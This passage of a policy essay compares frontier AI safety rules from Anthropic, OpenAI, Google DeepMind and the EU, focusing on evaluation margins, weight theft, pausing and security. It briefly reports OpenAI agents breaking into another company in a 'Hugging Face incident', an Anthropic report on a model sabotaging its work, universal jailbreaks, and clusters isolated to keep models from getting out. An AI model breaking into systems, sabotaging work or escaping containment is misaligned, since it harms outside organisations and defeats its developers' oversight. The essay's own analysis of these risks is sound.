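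These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and that promise ends if it loses the lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

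Anthropic also now thinks theft matters less for some dangers. In a May 2025 changelog entry, it explained why its ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The biological risk at that level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) a more likely cause of that than theft. This is reasonable if the insider keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but less convincing if the insider publishes them, because everyone then has an unguarded model and Anthropic cannot fix it as it could fix a jailbreak.

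### Rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and in the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by what a model lets people do. A "tool-augmented model" reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so the definition includes scaffolds. A model at the High threshold needs stronger security even during development. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

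Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators should test a version of the model that rarely refuses, use the best scaffolds available, and treat the result as a lower bound. But the framework matches testing to the access that outsiders are expected to have, and it lists fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights OpenAI will release. This explains the unusually thorough work on gpt-oss. A model that OpenAI means to keep on its own servers could go without the same testing, although a thief would have exactly the access that the gpt-oss team simulated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues more broadly that the sections on safeguards are a weak commitment because they don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

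Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised a safety buffer but didn't specify its size. The 2025 versions recommend security levels based on RAND's scale, which covers only the theft itself.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring what the margin inequality needs. It calls for evaluations that match what realistic misusers could get from a model, including with fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra inference compute. It also requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation and for improvements after the test, but companies choose the size of that margin. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how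 its practices fit the code and a Californian law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Rules | Whose improvements count | Numerical buffer | Methods invented after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anyone spending under 1% of the training cost | A factor of 6 | New tests every three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A moderately resourced group without confidential information | None | Headroom and an informal forecast up to the next test |
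| Anthropic, 2026 | Small teams up to leading states, depending on the ability | None | Plans for further monitoring in each risk report |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Depends on expected access; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | None | Results treated as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | No budget stated | Buffer of unstated size | New tests after three months of fine-tuning progress |
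| EU code, 2025 | Realistic misusers | Margin of unstated size | The margin must allow for them |

Only Anthropic's first policy gave a number, and Anthropic withdrew it after a year. None of the rules covers the whole period in which a stolen copy might be useful.

### What evaluators did in practice

According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Both methods were well known by then and took almost no effort to set up. In one field, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because ability was improving smoothly at the time.

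Anthropic recorded in the same log that it finished one round of tests three days late because the evaluators needed time to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That is sensible while models are far below a threshold, but outsiders can then spend twice as long improving on the methods used in the latest test before the next one.

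By 2026 it had become harder to judge how far a model was from a danger threshold. Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged in the system card, the safety document released with the model, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. A developer in this position can give good reasons for thinking its model is below the threshold without being able to say how far below it is.

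*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests another reason why one margin is not enough. It compares an attacker's money, equipment and expertise to a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A model that explains laboratory work adds little for someone with no laboratory, but it might give a team that has everything else the last thing it needs. The margin therefore differs from thief to thief, even when the test result is the same.

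In practice, the reply is reasonably strong when the thief is a gang using today's public methods, provided the evaluators did the work their rules describe and used large enough token budgets. AISI warns that many tests use budgets that are too small. The reply is much weaker when the thief is a state, an insider who takes the training code, or anyone who keeps the weights for several years.

### Astra in August 2026

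A developer can also learn too late how capable its model is. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. The evidence came from evaluations "over the past few days", and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement.

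OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the weights' protection and encryption. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

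On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, "with the right tools and access". Some of the change may reflect further training, since OpenAI had paused only part of the work. But OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer, and the weights existed throughout that time.

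A thief who stole Astra at the start of August would have taken a model that OpenAI had not yet classified as Critical and that was less well protected than it was a week later. The thief would not have needed to improve it much, if at all. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion before it had proof. But the case still shows that a company that intends to stop below a threshold can reach or pass it before it finds out, because it can only test a model after training it.

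If a model passed the next level during training, Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to lock down access to its weights immediately and meet to decide whether to delete them.

### Stopping earlier

The obvious remedy is to stop further from the threshold, and developers can use compute-equivalent gains to estimate roughly how much further. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, expects a thief to have methods worth a factor of five that its evaluators missed, and allows another factor of five for methods invented later. If these factors multiply, the developer has to set its alarm 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 times below the danger level, which is about one GPT generation by Epoch AI's historical measure. Testing after every doubling would reduce the factor to 50. Both fives are guesses, and the required gap would be smaller if the methods overlap.

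A developer that stops this early denies customers and researchers the use of the next generation of models, and may fall behind competitors. OpenAI says that suspending training on its most capable models in 2026 hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

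Anthropic's 2026 policy makes a stronger objection to stopping alone. If careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is convenient for a company that sells models, but the drawback of stopping a generation early is real. The argument applies less to a pause by all developers.

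Setting an early limit also requires a way to measure ability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed industry-wide ability limits, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

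A thief could make improvements like the one DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning, and a limit based on perplexity alone might hardly register them. The other evaluations would have to detect them, which would depend on how well evaluators elicit the model's abilities.

### Guarding models that pass their tests

A developer can instead protect a model as if it had already crossed the threshold. This helps even if the margin is wrong, because thieves cannot improve weights they never obtained.

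Good security is expensive. Anthropic expected in 2024 that its ASL-3 standard would require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which is 100 to 200 people in a company of 2,000. Protection against states would cost more and slow research down, since fewer people could handle the weights. OpenAI's new monitoring, one example of tighter controls, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That system watches what the models do, so protection against thieves would be an additional expense.

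A pause makes theft easier to prevent for models that have no customers. A company can keep very few copies of a shelved model, all on an isolated network, while a commercial model has to run on thousands of chips in many data centres. *Coordinated Pausing* recommends isolating a model as soon as it fails a test for dangerous abilities, and says that protection against theft may one day have to reach military standards. Isolating models that narrowly pass would cover the case that worried Karnofsky.

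OpenAI has already built some of the necessary barriers, but it built them to keep its models from getting out. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI has cut its frontier training clusters off from the internet since the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents broke into another company. Models on a cluster with no route to the internet should also be harder to steal from outside. OpenAI concedes that its new requirements slow model releases.

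Deletion is the most secure option for a model nobody uses. Anthropic's 2024 policy included it as a last resort for weights the company could not protect well enough. A company that deletes a model must pay to train it again if it later needs it, and loses the only way to find out what the model could have done.

### Retesting stored models

A developer that keeps the weights can test them again as methods improve. Each new scaffold or fine-tuning technique then raises E, the evaluators' own gain, and the developer can see its margin shrinking before any theft. The developer can then move the model to stronger security or delete it.

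Some of this work is cheap, such as rerunning simulated network attacks with larger token budgets. Repeating the gpt-oss exercise would cost far more and require specialists in biology and security. A developer would probably do so only for its strongest models.

Anthropic's 2024 policy applied its six-month rule to existing models as well as new ones. The 2026 policy requires a risk report every three to six months, but these reports must cover only models in public use and certain models used inside the company. A model that Anthropic had trained, tested and stored could fall outside this requirement, though the company may include it voluntarily. This makes sense for an ordinary business, because an unused model harms nobody, but for a pause it leaves out the models that matter most. CSIS recommends that government agencies require recurring evaluations of the models they buy, and a new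 assessment after any material change in performance. A similar rule for stored models would need a different trigger, such as the release of a better public scaffold, because the weights do not change.

Once a model has been stolen, retesting can only show the developer that it has become more dangerous, not recover the copy. This information may still help the people who defend networks or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

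*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop publishing research related to a dangerous model, so that others can't quickly build something similar. This could also slow a thief, who would lose access to some new methods. However, outside safety researchers would lose access to them too, and academics and companies outside the agreement could keep publishing.

### When anyone can download an equal model

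These measures may seem excessive if stolen models soon lose importance. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. On that estimate, someone who steals a newly released model has an advantage for about four months, until anyone can download one as good.

The advantage lasts longer if the model is unreleased. If a thief takes it three months before release, the gap becomes seven months. The average lag is also a poor guide to particular skills, since an open-weight model can match the frontier in programming but be well behind in biology. And the argument shows only that the theft makes little difference. If the downloadable model is dangerous too, anyone can use it to do harm.

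Developers' rules differ in how much weight they give to other developers' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy did not count them, because a dangerous model at another company did not make one of its own acceptable. OpenAI measures its High threshold in biology against the tools available in 2021, so newer open-weight models do not raise the threshold. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's current policy allows arguments of this kind, but the company must describe the absolute risk openly, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision if the argument plays a major part. The EU code goes further and exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download.

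A pause changes the calculation, because the four-month lag reflects how fast other developers are moving. If one company pauses alone, open-weight developers keep going and overtake its stored models within months. Both the theft and the pause would then matter little, since somebody else would train the dangerous model anyway. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

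If everyone pauses at the same moment, open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier. A stolen frontier model then keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts, so a two-year pause would give the thief a two-year advantage instead of a four-month one. Scaffolds and fine-tuning methods would also keep improving unless the pause covered them too. *Coordinated Pausing* would have a similar effect because it asks other developers to stop work on similar models and not to publish the weights of frontier ones. OpenAI also wants international discussions on safety standards to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

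A pause could instead set a ceiling and let everyone train up to it. Open-weight developers could then legally reach the stolen model's level, perhaps within a few months, and the theft would again lose most of its importance. But the same enhancements would work on the published models, and anyone could apply them without stealing anything. The ceiling would therefore have to be low enough that a model at that level would still be safe in anyone's hands after several years of improvements.
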